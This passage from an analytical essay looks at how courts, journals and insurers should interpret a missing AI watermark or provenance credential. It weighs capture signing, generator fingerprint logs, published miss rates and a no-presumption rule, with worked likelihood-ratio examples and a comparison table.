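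Editing is another difficulty, because a signature made at capture no longer matches once somebody crops the picture. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026), a study of how AI editing destroys watermarks, recommends that editing suites keep signed logs of each change and treat the watermark as a secondary signal. It also warns that a missing watermark does not prove that a picture came from somewhere other than the marked source, since an ordinary AI edit may have erased it. Logs have gaps too, and as Jia and colleagues put it, provenance "cannot rule out events that were not" recorded.

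Farid expects adoption to be slow because people keep their phones for years. A rule that accepted only signed pictures would exclude people with older phones, along with anyone who turned signing off for safety. The fairest rule would require signatures only from institutions that choose their own equipment. A court can reasonably expect signed pictures from a police force but should not expect them from a tenant with an old phone.

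### Asking the companies that run the generators

Farid has proposed that AI companies store a hash or fingerprint of every image they generate, along with when and by whom it was created. If an image turned up in court, someone could then ask each company whether its generator had made it.

This design can still identify generated media after someone deliberately strips the watermark and metadata. Suppose the landlord made his video with a commercial generator whose owner kept fingerprints of its output. He can remove the watermark and metadata from his copy, but he cannot reach the company's database, and a match there would probably decide the case.

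If every company the tenant's lawyer asked answered "no", the strength of that evidence would depend on how many companies had been asked. Suppose those companies account for 70% of fakes of this kind, and their searches recognise 80% of altered copies. The searches would then catch 56% of such fakes, and an empty result would have a likelihood ratio of 2.3. That is better than a typical watermark check on a file whose marks somebody has removed, but a fake made on the landlord's own computer would not appear in any company's database.

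Companies would have to store fingerprints, since an exact hash would no longer match once the landlord saved the video in another format. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints too unreliable for automatic public results, because two different pictures can share one and an attacker can create such a collision on purpose. They consider them useful for manual investigation, where a person compares the candidate with the file. That works best if the company also keeps a small copy of the original, which adds to storage costs. Costs are higher for video, since a company may need fingerprints for each frame and for the soundtrack.

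Privacy is the harder objection, because a database of everything people have generated would contain a great deal unrelated to fraud. The EU code makes logging optional, restricts it to outputs, and requires companies to let users control what is logged and how long it is kept. Those safeguards would protect ordinary users, but a forger could use them to erase the evidence. As a compromise, companies could keep only fingerprints, for a fixed period long enough to outlast most lawsuits, and release a match only on a court order. This would still require changing the code's promise of user control, and it would benefit only a small number of litigants.

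### Publishing how often marks go missing

Even with an honestly worded results page, users don't know how much weight to give a search that finds nothing. A company could publish its detector's miss rates for original files, screenshots, heavily cropped copies and files that someone has altered to evade detection. The examiner in the eviction case didn't have the rate for files altered in this way. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the documents for Google's new site.

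The EU code requires signatories to measure error rates on varied content, including content that has been compressed, cropped, screen-recorded or attacked in plausible ways. They may use internal benchmarks until common ones exist. They must also report the results, but the code does not clearly require them to do so publicly. Authorities can request the documentation, but a tenant's lawyer would have to rely on the company having published it.

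No single company can measure coverage, because it depends on which tools fakers choose. Fact-checkers could estimate the combined rate of coverage, survival and detection, c·s·d. They might run every available checker on 500 fakes that they had exposed by other means and publish the share in which they found a mark. If they found marks in 150, the combined rate would be 30%, give or take four points, and the likelihood ratio of an empty search would be about 1.4. The sample would favour fakes that were easy to expose, which probably keep their marks more often, so the ratio for all fakes would be lower.

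Publishing miss rates could show forgers which edits work best, but they can already learn this by testing edits on a public checker, so secrecy mainly disadvantages honest users. A more serious problem is that readers may assume a rate measured on ordinary files applies to every file. Companies should present a miss rate as a lower limit and note that the detector will probably miss more marks when someone had a reason to remove them.

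### Who benefits when marking spreads

Better coverage and shared detectors make a missing mark stronger evidence of authenticity, which helps the most careful fakers. Suppose one fake in ten comes from a careful maker, and checkers find marks in only 2% of those fakes and 30% of the others. An empty result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and an observer who started at even odds should be 58% sure that an unmarked item is authentic. If new laws and shared detectors raise the 30% to 90% while the 2% stays the same, the ratio becomes 5.3 and the observer should be 84% sure.

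People now trust the same fake much more, even though its careful maker has done nothing differently. No wording on the results page can fully prevent this, because 84% is the right answer for someone who knows only the averages. Young and colleagues describe a similar paradox for software that looks for traces of AI, in which better performance leads people to trust the software more and the fakes it misses do more harm.

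Wider marking is still worth having because, in this example, it cuts the share of fakes that pass the check from 73% to 19%, and many fewer people see a fake without a warning. The harm falls on the victims of careful forgers, such as the tenant, and it would grow if more forgers took care because a clean result had become more convincing. If careful forgers came to produce four fakes in ten, the ratio would fall to 2.2 and the observer should be only 69% sure, but someone still using the old figures would be 84% sure. Published rates would therefore need frequent updating and would always lag behind what forgers were doing.

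Spreading authenticity credentials would cancel much of the careful maker's advantage, but it would also cast suspicion on honest people without them. If 80% of genuine photographs carried a readable credential, a missing one would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Multiplying this by the 5.3 for a missing AI mark gives about 1.1, assuming the two kinds of loss are unrelated. An observer who found neither signal would be back at 52% confidence that a photograph was genuine, but someone who looked only for a credential would be just 17% confident. A woman whose old phone cannot sign photographs would face that suspicion even though the missing credential is no evidence in her case.

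Official advice is already moving towards suspicion of media without credentials. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*, written for scientists who submit images to journals and funders, predicts that as provenance tools spread, "the absence of provenance may then raise concern". It recommends a culture in which reviewers are sceptical of images without credentials and examine them further. The same page warns that a missing credential or watermark does not prove a file authentic, but its advice encourages the opposite error of treating a missing credential as a sign of fakery.

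Further examination could be harmless if it means asking every author for the raw data, but it is unfair if it falls mainly on researchers with older equipment. The office notes that some platforms strip metadata, some instruments create no record, and users have to turn on Content Credentials in Photoshop. A journal that knows a laboratory's microscope signs its images has a good reason to ask why one is unsigned. If the journal doesn't know this, the missing signature should not affect how closely anyone examines the image.

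### A rule that silence creates no presumption

Courts, journals and insurers could adopt a rule like this: "A missing provenance signal creates no presumption that an item is authentic or fabricated. Anyone who relies on its absence must show that a signal would probably have been present and that the search would probably have found it." Evidence law already sets similar conditions for relying on the absence of a business record. Under this rule, a defendant could cite the missing signature on a clip supposedly from a police body camera if that camera normally signs its footage. The landlord could not rely on his printout unless he showed that a fake he made would have carried a mark.

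People would still have a reason to sign photographs under the rule, because a valid signature would remain evidence in the photographer's favour. An opponent might argue that fewer people will adopt credentials if a missing one has no consequences, and Susser and colleagues' point that suspicion deters deletion is a version of this argument. The rule would also have to apply to software. An insurer's claims system could record an empty search as "no information" and handle the claim as if no search had taken place. Jurors might draw the inference anyway, which is a reason for judges to keep a bare printout from them.

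### The designs compared

Researchers have tested little of this on users. The closest evidence, on positive-only display, comes from the feed experiments, which labelled some AI images and left other images unlabelled. None of the experiments on labels or detectors tested the wording of the message shown when a provenance search finds nothing, which would be the easiest thing to test.

| Design | Premise it repairs or blocks | Main objection | Reply | Tested on users? |
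|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only results with a stated scope | Blocks equivalence | A blank can still imply approval | Describe the search in a sentence | Blanks in feeds, yes; scope wording, no |
| High-confidence display | Blocks equivalence | Hides AI marks on altered copies | Show weaker results separately | No |
| Shared detectors | Repairs detection | Forgers can test their fakes | Limit checks and keep a mark in reserve | No |
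| Signing at capture | Replaces silence with a positive signal | Privacy, older devices, forged signatures | Change keys often, revoke stolen ones, and require signatures only from institutions | No |
| Company logs | Repairs survival | Privacy and storage costs | Keep fingerprints for a fixed period and release matches by court order | No |
| Published miss and coverage rates | Shows how far coverage, survival and detection hold | Averages leave out careful forgers | Present miss rates as lower limits and coverage rates as upper limits | No |
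| No presumption from silence | Blocks typicality and equivalence | Discourages people from adopting credentials | A valid signature still helps its owner | No |
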